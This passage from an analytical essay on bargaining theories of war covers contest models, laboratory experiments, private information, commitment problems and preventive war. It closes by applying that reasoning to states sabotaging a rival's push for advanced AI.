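A starts with 2.3 times B's resources. When the decisiveness of conflict, m, is 2, B has already used up its resources but still ends up much closer to A than it began. A gains in relative terms only when m is close to 4 or higher. This agrees with Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side increases its relative advantage only when conflict is decisive enough.

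In this example, raising m from 1 to 4 makes conflict more decisive and increases the rich side A's share of the output from half to 71%. A's income still falls from 50 to 46, because the two sides put so much into fighting that there is less to win.

The lecture notes work out a similar limit for a prize that comes from outside. If the prize is worth 100 to both nations, m is 1 and they fight equally well, each wants to spend 25 units on fighting. A nation with at least 25 units therefore does as well as any richer rival. A nation with only 9 units spends all of them. Its richer rival then spends 21 and wins 70% of the time, and the net payoffs are 49 for the rich nation and 21 for the poor one. The poorer nation spends everything it has whenever the prize is worth more than four times its resources. If neither nation has enough resources for the effort it wants, both spend everything, and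 their net payoffs are in proportion to their resources.

A good criticism in the notes is that the paradox's equal result depends on assuming that skill at fighting is unrelated to wealth, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If a rich nation can buy better weapons or training, each unit of its effort is more effective, and it can stay ahead even when a poorer opponent spends as much.

### Testing the paradox in the laboratory

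Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. They compared the subjects' choices with the Nash equilibrium and with a cooperative outcome that gives the group a larger total income. Some subjects had a new, randomly chosen partner in each round, and others kept the same partner throughout.

The subjects' choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome, and the results supported the paradox of power. But the subjects cooperated more than they would have in equilibrium, especially when they kept the same partner. Their choices were also further from the equilibrium in the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment, and when one partner departed from it, the other tended to depart in the same direction. Durham and colleagues suggest that some pairs were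 learning to cooperate.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues later ran an experiment with an extended version of this kind of game and also found that repeated interaction greatly reduced fighting. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of early conflict. Even without repetition, allowing defeated players to destroy resources could reduce the effort players put into fighting, presumably because it left less for the winner to take.

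These experiments show that people facing the model's incentives behave roughly as it predicts. But they can't measure how decisive effort is in a real conflict, and the paradox depends on that.

### Spending more than the equilibrium

In contests for a fixed prize, people usually spend more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Millner and Pratt found this in the first such experiment, in 1989. Their subjects competed in pairs for $8, so the equilibrium was to spend $2 each, but on average they spent significantly more. Sheremeta's 2013 survey covers 30 experiments with equal contestants and m = 1. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by between 10% and 256%. The median overspending across the survey was 72%.

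If two people competing for 100 both overspend by 72%, they each spend 43 instead of 25. Each still wins half the time, so the expected payoff falls from 25 to 7. In several of the experiments, subjects lost money on average.

The median is probably too high for a dispute between two sides, because many of the experiments had more contestants. In one study that Sheremeta cites, subjects overspent by 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Sheremeta's own regression on the 30 experiments explains 45% of the variation in overspending, and it predicts overspending of about 22% when two players each start with an amount equal to the prize and change opponents between rounds.

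Some of the overspending seems to come from mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, and the equilibrium effort was 22.5. Subjects spent an average of 29.3 when they had a budget of 60 and 21.0 when they had 40. Choosing at random between zero and the full budget would have produced averages of 30 and 20. The subjects can't all have been choosing at random, but the budget had a large effect on their spending even though it should not have changed the equilibrium. Sheremeta cautions that subjects with a larger budget are also richer, which may make them more willing to spend.

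Mistaken beliefs about the opponent are a less promising explanation for overspending. With two equal contestants and a prize of 100, the best reply to any effort by the opponent is at most 25, the equilibrium amount, so a wrong guess should lead to spending too little. This does not hold for larger groups, although Sheremeta applies it to contests generally. In his four-player contest, a subject who expected the other three to spend only 30 in total would do best to spend 30, which is above the equilibrium of 22.5. His stronger evidence is that people who see their opponent's effort before choosing their own still overspend.

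Other subjects seem to want to win for its own sake. After 30 rounds of the contest for 120, Sheremeta had his subjects compete for a prize of zero, telling them they would still have to pay for any effort they made. More than 40% of them spent something, and those who did tended to have spent more when there was money to win (the correlation was 0.31). These people wanted more than the cash prize, so part of their apparent overspending may have been sensible given what they wanted. In a 2018 review, Sheremeta adds two more possible causes of overspending. Some people care about doing better than their opponent, and impulsive people tend to spend more.

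Contest theory underestimates how much people spend, but it is better at predicting how their spending changes. The 2018 review finds that effort rises with the size of the prize and falls when the outcome depends more on luck. The theory predicts contests between groups less well. Groups overspend even more than individuals, and larger groups tend to win even where the theory predicts that a smaller one should.

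## Private information about strength and resolve

The contest models assume that each side knows the other's resources, skill and valuation of the prize. Real opponents often know less than this, and they may disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, then, as noted earlier, no division satisfies both when

p + r > 1 + c_A + c_B.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins. If each puts its own chance of winning at 0.58, each insists on at least 0.48, and they can still make a deal because these demands total less than 1. If each puts its chance at 0.7, each insists on at least 0.6, and they can't. Writers on war call this mutual optimism, although only one side has to think itself the favourite. Estimates of 0.45 and 0.8 also rule out a deal, because they add up to more than 1.2, the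 value of the prize plus both sides' losses from fighting.

Fearon gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimated chances of winning added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government made no real concessions because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

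### Why the two sides do not compare notes

Japan's estimate was better because it had private information. Its intelligence service clearly understood Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. If Japan's leaders could have shared this information with the Russians, they might have got the concessions they wanted without a war.

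Japan could not simply tell Russia how strong it was, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it. A weak Japan would have made the same claims to get better terms. Explaining how it planned to win would have supported Japan's claims but made winning less likely. A side that could prove its strength without weakening itself would avoid both problems, and AI agents able to verify one another's disclosures might manage this. For human rivals, AI may make things worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite images can reveal a data centre's capacity but not which algorithms it runs.

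Resolve is just as hard to communicate. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. This had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how firmly it backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

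### Making a demand without knowing the other side's cost

Two sides can also fight when they agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6 and that A's cost of fighting is 0.1. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.35, and only B knows which. A demands a share of the stake, and B must accept or fight.

B accepts any demand up to p + c_B, which is 0.65 if its cost is low and 0.95 if its cost is high. A's two sensible options are therefore to demand 0.65 or 0.95.

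| A's demand | A's payoff if B's cost is low | A's payoff if B's cost is high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 (safe) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 (risky) | 0.50 (war) | 0.95 |

If s is the probability that B's cost is low, A's expected payoff from the risky demand is 0.95 − 0.45s. This is more than the 0.65 A gets by making sure of peace whenever s is below 2/3. If s is one half, A expects 0.725 from the risky demand, so it does better by accepting an even chance of war. Economists call this choice between a larger demand and a lower risk of war the risk-return trade-off.

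In general, A takes the risk when

s < (c_H − c_L) / (c_H + c_A),

where c_H and c_L are B's high and low costs. A wider gap between B's possible costs makes A bolder, and a higher cost of its own makes it more cautious. If c_A were 0.5 instead of 0.1, A would take the risk only if s were below about 0.35.

If A takes the risk and B's cost turns out to be low, they fight, and A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.35. The safe demand would have left B with the same 0.35 and given A 0.65. A regrets its demand afterwards, even though that demand had the higher expected payoff when A made it. Fearon proves a similar result for a continuous range of costs, in which A always runs some risk of war if its own cost is small enough. This refutes Blainey's suggestion that sides that agree on their relative strength are very unlikely to fight.

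B could try to prevent the war by announcing that its cost of fighting is low. But a B with a high cost would make the same announcement, because A's safe demand would leave it with 0.35 instead of 0.05, so A learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon shows that if talking does not itself reduce B's payoff and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

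That result depends on the sides having few options. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a threatened state that can do more than back down or stand firm. If it comes to see another state as hostile, it may build up arms, change alliances or strike first. Sounding hostile can therefore be dangerous, and Trager finds that even statements that do not directly affect payoffs can then change what others believe about a state's intentions.

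### Signals that a bluffer would not send

To convince A, B must do something it would not do if it were bluffing. Suppose the costs are the same, but A would now leave B a share of 0.4 if it thought B's cost was low and 0.3 if it thought B's cost was high. War is worth 0.35 to a low-cost B and 0.05 to a high-cost B.

B might first try an expensive display, such as a parade. A bluffer gains 0.1 by being believed, so the parade must cost at least 0.1 to deter bluffing. But that would leave a low-cost B with at most 0.3, which is less than it expects from war, so it would not hold the parade either.

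Now suppose B can mobilise its army, but doing so has a 0.3 probability of starting a war by accident. A bluffer who mobilises expects 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.295, slightly less than the 0.3 it gets by admitting its weakness. A low-cost B who mobilises expects 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.385, more than the 0.35 it expects from war. Mobilising works as a signal because an accidental war hurts a bluffer more than it hurts a resolute side.

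Mobilisation works as a signal only by causing a war three times in ten. This illustrates Fearon's point that costly signals do not generally remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may increase it. His other examples of such signals include building weapons, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that leaders would be punished for at home if they backed down.

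War can itself be a signal to others. Fearon suggests that a small nation such as Finland or the Chechens may fight a losing war against a large one to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Such a side may reject terms worth more than p − c_A because it also hopes to gain something outside the present dispute.

### Uncertain costs and uncertain strength

A can make the risky demand in the earlier example because it can issue an ultimatum. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, ask whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace when either side can always refuse the terms and fight.

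Researchers cannot examine every procedure, so they use a theorem called the revelation principle. It concerns procedures in which each side privately reports what it knows to a neutral mediator, who follows a fixed rule to decide the outcome. Any equilibrium of any procedure has the same results as some rule of this kind under which both sides do best by reporting truthfully. So if no such rule keeps the peace, no procedure does.

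When the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs, a mediator can avoid war by proposing x = p. In the example with p = 0.6, A gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war, and a low-cost B gets 0.4 instead of 0.35. Both accept without revealing their costs. But a resolute (low-cost) B gets no more than a high-cost B under this rule. If a procedure never leads to war, a high-cost B can safely imitate a low-cost B, so both must expect the same settlement. Fey and Ramsay conclude that a side can profit from high resolve only if there is some risk of war.

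Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with, because there is no commonly known p for the mediator to propose. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Equally strong sides each win half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time. A strong side doesn't know its opponent's strength, so it expects to win 65% of the time. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, a strong side must receive at least 0.55 on average to agree to a settlement. A weak side can pretend to be strong, so under a procedure that never leads to war it must also receive at least 0.55 on average. The two sides would then need at least 1.1 in total, but the stake is worth only 1. Every procedure therefore leaves some risk of war, even though both sides know that some division would be better.

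If fighting cost each side 0.15 instead, an equal split would always keep the peace. A third party could also guarantee peace by adding 0.1 to the stake. Fey and Ramsay's general threshold is the inequality for mutual optimism, applied to the strongest possible version of each side. Here, 0.65 + 0.65 is more than 1.2 but not more than 1.3.

### Whether rational sides can both be optimistic

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay use a dice game to show why a rational side might not remain optimistic when its opponent is also willing to fight. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins one unit from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

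Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6 if she considered only her own die. But Bob would reason in the same way, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4. Alice therefore can't win with a 4 and should decline. Bob also declines with a 4, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves only 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and lose their fees. So neither player should agree to play, whatever they roll.

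Fey and Ramsay prove that the same reasoning prevents war between rational sides if war requires both to choose it and either can insist on a settlement. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that the second condition lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. They return to the ultimatum but make the uncertainty about strength instead of cost, and find that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic.

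But Slantchev and Tarar's definition of optimism is looser than the inequality. Suppose B would win 50% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A can demand a share of 0.6, which either type of B would accept, or 0.8, which only a weak B would accept. The higher demand is better for A if the probability that B is strong is below one half, and Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic in that case. If that probability is 0.4, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.62, and a strong B puts its chance at 0.5. These estimates add up to 1.12, which is less than 1.2, so A and a strong B would both prefer a settlement that gives A between 0.52 and 0.6 to fighting. A still demands 0.8, and a strong B fights rather than accept.

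A's gamble causes the war in this example, since the two estimates are compatible with a settlement. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay reply that when either side can start a war, war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism can occur without war. This seems right, but it also limits their earlier result to conflicts that require both sides' consent, such as duels, and so excludes invasions.

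Leaders also show little sign of reasoning as Alice and Bob should. If private information about strength mattered much, a leader facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that his own side is less likely to win than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revised their views of an opponent's resolve. He suggested that leaders may disagree about strength more because wars are hard to predict than because either side has private information.

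### Learning by fighting

When B refuses an ultimatum, A has reason to think that B is strong. But A doesn't respond with a better offer before anyone is hurt, because if refusing always brought a better offer, a weak B would refuse too. Fighting gives A better evidence of B's strength because it is harder to fake than a refusal.

Suppose A still thinks B is strong with probability 0.4, and that B wins a battle 50% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. If B wins the first battle, A uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability that B is strong to 53%. If the costs and the stake haven't changed, A should now make the safe demand, and the war ends. If B loses, the probability falls to 32% and A keeps demanding 0.8. On this view, a war continues until the two sides' expectations are close enough for them to settle.

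Other states can learn from a war too. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) cites Tchaouchev's study of how cannon spread in the fifteenth century. Uncertainty about the new weapon increased conflict at first, but later battlefield demonstrations brought states' beliefs closer together and reduced conflict.

### When a side can choose what it knows

A state may have to spend money to learn its own strength, for example by holding secret exercises or testing weapons. Gibilisco and colleagues add this choice to the ultimatum game. Before A makes its offer, B can pay to learn how well it would do in a war, and A can't see whether B has done so.

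Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. If B knows only this range, it expects a payoff of 0.3 from war, so A would like to offer 0.3, the least B would accept. But that offer makes B indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when B gains the most from learning its actual chance of winning.

With these numbers, their formulas give a 20% chance of war when learning costs less than 0.01 of the stake, because B then always learns and sometimes finds it is too strong to accept A's offer. As the cost of learning rises to about 0.06, B learns less often, but A also offers less, and the chance of war rises to 38%. Above that cost, B never learns and there is no war.

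More uncertainty usually makes war more likely in this model, but not always. Suppose instead that B's chance of winning is known to be 0.6 and B is unsure only of its own cost of fighting, which averages 0.1. A's cost is 0.05, and finding out its own cost would take 0.05 from B's payoff. If B's possible costs span a range of 0.4 or less, B doesn't find out and there is no war. At a range of 0.5 the chance of war is 56%, and it climbs to 71% as the range approaches 0.9. It then drops to 67% because B now always learns its cost, and sometimes discovers that it should accept a low offer from A that it would otherwise have rejected.

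This reversal requires that B might benefit from the fighting itself. When the range is 0.9, for example, B's cost can be anything from −0.35 to 0.55, and a negative cost is a benefit. When the uncertainty is entirely about costs, the reversal occurs only if B's benefit might exceed A's cost, and if it does, no division would satisfy both. More uncertainty never makes war less likely when it is entirely about relative strength.

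### Long wars and the approach of war in 1939

Powell accepts that private information explains a good deal about war but has two objections to relying on it. One is that it doesn't explain long wars well. If wars continue because the sides are still learning about each other, they should end once the sides have learned enough. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Fearon himself later observed that after a few years of an insurgency, both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Wars between states fit the theory better. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more.

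Fey and Ramsay show that their main results still hold when the sides can bargain between rounds of fighting, so the informational theory does not require war to be a single, final gamble. But this does not explain why the sides would need ten years of fighting to learn about each other's strength and resolve. The desire for a reputation among third parties might better explain such a long war, since a side can still want that reputation after its opponent has nothing left to learn.

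Powell's other objection is that Britain, in the case described earlier, became less willing to make concessions to Hitler as it learned more about him.

Powell considers one possible reply, that the important uncertainty was Germany's. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler could reasonably doubt that it would fight for Poland. Powell grants that this fits the events of 1939 and the quiet months that followed, but he finds it much harder to attribute Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 to doubts about Britain's resolve.

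Powell concludes that uncertainty helps explain Britain's early concessions, but that Britain and Germany would probably have fought even if each had known everything about the other.

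## Agreements that one side will later break

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if the balance of power between them is about to change. The side that is stronger today might accept a generous settlement if it expected the settlement to last, but its rival would have no reason to keep to the terms after becoming the stronger side. The same kind of commitment problem would undermine a coin toss between two claimants to a throne.

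Suppose A and B dispute a stake that is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A fight reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. The winner of a fight this year keeps the stake for both years. A would win a fight with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.1 next year.

If A fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. To prevent an attack, B can hand over the whole stake this year, which is worth 1 to A, and promise A a share next year. But next year B will expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a fight, so it will not leave A with more than 0.2. A can therefore get at most 1.2 from peace, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting, so it attacks.

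The war is still wasteful. B expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from it, so the two sides together expect 1.8 out of a possible 2. Both would do better under a treaty that gave A 0.7 of the stake in both years, since A would get 1.4 and B would get 0.6. B would sign such a treaty this year. But next year B would expect 0.8 from fighting and only 0.3 from keeping the treaty, and A can foresee that B would break it.

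A's attack is preventive, meaning that a declining side strikes before its rival becomes stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not fear a later attack. In his example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have gained a great deal of bargaining power from American reliance on oil. A also need not be unsure of B's intentions. A and B agree about who would win in each year, and this agreement is part of the reason they fight.

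### How large and how fast the shift must be

Peace is possible if the shift is smaller. If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, B will let A have up to 0.6 of the stake next year. Even if B drives the hardest possible bargain then, A can still get 0.4, which is what it would expect from fighting at that point. The table assumes that B concedes the whole stake this year.

| A's chance next year | A's total from peace if it bargains well next year | A's total from peace if B bargains well next year | A's payoff from fighting now | Result |
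| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | A attacks |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Depends on next year's bargaining |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Peace is possible |

The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose a stake worth 1 recurs each year for three years, a fight costs each side 0.1, and A's chance of winning starts at 0.6. A expects 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7 from fighting at once. If A's chance drops to 0.1 next year, B will expect 1.7 from fighting for the last two years' stakes and will leave A at most 0.3. Even if A gets the whole stake this year, peace gives it at most 1.3, so it attacks. If A's chance instead falls to 0.35 next year and 0.1 the year after, B will expect only 1.2 from a fight next year and will leave A up to 0.8. Peace can then give A as much as 1.8. The total decline is the same, but B has a second year in which to compensate A before reaching full strength.

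Powell puts this into a general condition. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what each side can secure by fighting in period t, let S be the total value of the stake from then on, and let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a side gives to a payoff one period later. If B is the rising side, bargaining breaks down when

δM_B(t + 1) − M_B(t) > S − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is how much B's position improves in one period, and the right side is how much fighting would destroy. In the first example, with δ equal to 1, B's payoff from fighting rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while a fight would destroy only 0.2.

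The condition is simpler when the stake recurs indefinitely, both sides are patient, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake in every period. If A's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ and then stay there, A attacks when

Δ > d / (1 − d).

If war would destroy a tenth of the stake, a fall of just over 0.11 in A's chance of winning is enough to make A prefer war now. If war would destroy a fifth, A's chance must fall by more than 0.25. If war would destroy half, it would have to fall by more than 1, which is impossible, so a risk-neutral side would never start a war that destructive merely to prevent a shift in power.

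Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, revolutions and civil wars. In one of them, the poor are sometimes organised enough to threaten a revolution. To prevent one, the rich could promise to redistribute wealth for years to come, but they would stop once the threat had passed, so the poor may revolt while they can. Humanity could also be the declining side if AI systems were becoming more powerful than people.

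### The longer future in the laboratory

The longer the two sides expect to deal with each other, the more the declining side has to lose from the shift in power. This reverses the usual argument that a longer future encourages cooperation. Tingley tested the prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future* by varying how likely a game was to continue.

In each round, a proposer offered a responder a share of a resource worth 1. If the responder accepted, they divided the resource as proposed and, if the game continued, bargained again in the next round. If the responder rejected the offer, each paid 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the resource for as long as the game lasted. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second round on, so the responder was the declining side. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.3 in one treatment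 and 0.7 in the other.

With a continuation probability of 0.7, a responder who rejects the first offer expects 0.7/0.3 − 0.2 = 2.13. If the responder accepts, the proposer will offer only 0.24 in each later round, so even accepting the whole resource in the first round yields a total of 1.56. The responder should therefore reject any first offer. With a continuation probability of 0.3, rejecting is worth only 0.8, and the responder should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

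Each treatment had 36 subjects, who played a series of anonymous opponents and then repeated the whole set of pairings. The second time, responders rejected 63% of first-round offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was not (p = 0.08, one-tailed). The difference was larger among offers of at least 0.7, of which they rejected 61% and 35% respectively. The first time, the rejection rates for all offers combined were almost the same, which Tingley attributes to inexperience.

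The theory predicted the direction of the effect much better than the amount of conflict. It implied that responders would reject every first offer in one treatment and none in the other. Part of the conflict in the short game came from proposers offering too little, since the average first offer was 0.63 even in the second repetition. But responders also rejected about a third of the offers of 0.7 or more, so low offers don't explain all of the conflict.

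Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (*Political Science Research and Methods*, 2017) found that the commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict in laboratory bargaining. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference to that rate. This supports Powell's view that war can occur without uncertainty, but it leaves open how much private information matters when the balance of power is stable.

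### Preventive motives in actual wars

The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about the First World War. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and so threatened Austria-Hungary's internal stability.

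Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for peace. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have had every reason to adopt one. The promise would also have been hard to monitor. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

He still doubts that this logic alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. A preventive motive made them more willing to risk war, and misjudgements of resolve then led to it. This seems a better use of the theory than Taylor's generalisation, because a declining state may prefer war now to war later but prefer a diplomatic victory to both.

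According to the record of a November 1937 conference, which Powell cites, Hitler expected Germany's relative strength to peak between 1943 and 1945 and was determined to gain more territory by then.

A rising side can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In the two-year example, suppose B could transfer enough resources to keep A's chance of winning at 0.5 next year. B could then keep the peace by giving A 0.9 of the stake this year and 0.4 next year. B would keep 0.7 in total, more than the 0.5 it expects from war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. A state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

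### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift because one side waits. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the victim of the first shot may not be alive to retaliate.

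Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.08 of the prize by fighting. A will leave B in peace only if its share is at least 0.65 − 0.08 = 0.57. B wins with probability 0.55 if it attacks first, so it insists on at least 0.47 and will leave A no more than 0.53, which means no division can satisfy both. This is because attacking first instead of second raises A's chance of winning by 0.20, more than the 0.16 that the two sides together lose by fighting.

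| A's chance if it attacks first | A's chance if B attacks first | Least A will accept | Most B will leave A | Width of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.53 | None |

Some agreements are still better than war for both sides. If both attacked at once and A had a 0.55 chance of winning, A's expected payoff would be 0.47 and B's would be 0.37. Both would do better with a division that gave A 0.55 and B 0.45, but each would have reason to break it by attacking. Fearon therefore distinguishes the "de facto" bargaining range, which contains only agreements that neither side has reason to break, from the range of agreements that both would accept if someone could enforce them.

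Powell shows that the advantage of striking first can cause war through the same mechanism as preventive war. If A bargains instead of attacking, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning can fall from 0.65 to 0.45. A's decision to wait has then shifted power by more than the cost of fighting, even though neither army has grown.

The argument requires that attacking first improves the odds of winning. If attacking is instead merely cheaper than defending, the range of stable divisions narrows, but Fearon finds that this creates no commitment problem. New weapons might also make stalemate less likely and total victory or defeat more likely. States that care most about survival would then find war more dangerous, so this kind of offensive advantage could make peace easier.

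Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often rule out every stable division. In 1914, many European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but their countries had been at peace with the same military technology before July. First strikes became a concern only late in the crisis, and even then leaders had to weigh them against the political disadvantages of appearing to start the war.

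He thinks it more likely that these advantages contribute to war by narrowing the range. In the middle row of the table, a range of 0.06 remains. If one side doesn't know exactly where that range lies, or tries to signal its resolve by mobilising, a small mistake can now make both sides prefer fighting. Fearon argues that relatively few signals of this kind were enough to commit both sides to war in 1914.

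### Stakes that make their owner stronger

A concession can shift the balance of power. For example, holding the Golan Heights makes it easier to attack or defend. A state may be willing to give up such territory if that would settle the dispute, but the new owner can use its stronger position to demand more.

Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to put more pressure on Finland. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to make a credible promise not to do this may have caused or contributed to a war that both sides clearly wanted to avoid. Someone who looked only at the islands might have thought the two governments were fighting over something nearly worthless or impossible to divide.

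A chain of concessions does not have to end in war, however. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell analyses, a state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it holds. If every small transfer changes that chance only slightly, the two states never fight. The dissatisfied state takes territory a little at a time, each time demanding the most its opponent will give up without fighting.

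A small transfer of territory can cause a sudden jump in power, as when a state gains control of a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war if both sides are patient enough. Since rivers and ridges are common, this would make strategic territory a very widespread cause of war.

Powell shows that this result depends partly on the costs of war, which become negligible in Fearon's model when patient states compare them with an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction d of those benefits, bargaining power also matters. A state that must give up territory but can dictate the terms keeps everything saved by avoiding war, so it fights only if the jump in its opponent's chance of winning is larger than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of the benefits. If the state demanding the territory can dictate the terms, the other state keeps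 none of those savings, and even a small jump can still cause a war. Most hills and rivers probably don't shift the odds by a quarter, so strategic territory should be most dangerous when the state that wants it can also set the terms.

### Why such wars can end in a negotiated peace

If two sides fight because neither can trust an agreement, we would expect them to keep fighting until one wins or something makes agreements enforceable. The Allies' demand for unconditional surrender from January 1943 fits this account, since they did not believe a deal with Hitler would hold. But Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, points out that most wars between states end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars, and outside guarantees don't account for all of these. Often the combatants seem to have learned something from fighting that made a settlement possible.

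His explanation combines a commitment problem with private information. A government does not know whether the rebels it faces are strong or weak, and it would like to offer terms that only weak rebels would accept. But weak rebels who accept reveal their weakness, and the government can then cut its offer, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

Suppose a region produces 1 a year, rebels get 0.2 from each year of fighting, and the discount factor is 0.95. The government can never defeat strong rebels, but weak rebels have a 10% chance of being wiped out in each year of war. Once the government knows which kind it faces, it offers strong rebels 0.2 a year and weak rebels 0.07, the least that each would accept. Weak rebels who fight for one more year and then get the terms meant for strong rebels expect 3.62 in total. If they reveal that they are weak, the reduced payments in later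 years are worth 1.31, so the government would have to offer them 2.31 in the first year, more than twice what the region produces in a year.

Strong rebels would also accept an offer aimed at weak rebels, take the money and return to war. The government therefore fights for a time without making a serious offer. If the rebels survive long enough, the government becomes confident that they are strong and offers terms that either kind would accept.

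A negotiated settlement is therefore not evidence that the two sides could have trusted each other from the start. But it counts against explaining the war by commitment problems alone, unless one can say what changed before the settlement. In Fearon's model, the government's belief about the rebels changes, so his explanation needs both of the mechanisms that Powell separates.

### A race for advanced AI

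In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would have reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through advanced AI. An AI system far more capable than people might give its owner decisive new weapons, much faster economic growth or a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Other states could then no longer punish the owner for breaking earlier promises, so a lagging state would have a motive to attack while it still could.

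This closely follows the two-year example. The lagging state might be happy for its rival to build the system if the rival could guarantee to share the benefits and respect its independence. It would attack because it couldn't rely on a promise to do so, even if it believed the rival's present leaders were sincere.

The argument is much weaker as a prediction of nuclear war. If a war would destroy half or more of what the two states are disputing, Powell's condition fails however large the shift in power. A cyberattack or a strike on a few data centres would destroy far less, but it may not stop the shift, because the rival still has its researchers and algorithms and can rebuild. Powell's model assumes that fighting settles the dispute permanently, whereas a lagging state that only delays its rival must be ready to attack again, and each attack may lead to a larger war. Suppose sabotage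 destroyed 2% of the stake but had a one-in-five chance of escalating into a war that destroyed 80%. The average loss would be about 18% of the stake. Even if the attack was certain to be as decisive as a war, it would be justified only if the lagging state's chance of winning was about to fall by more than 21 percentage points.

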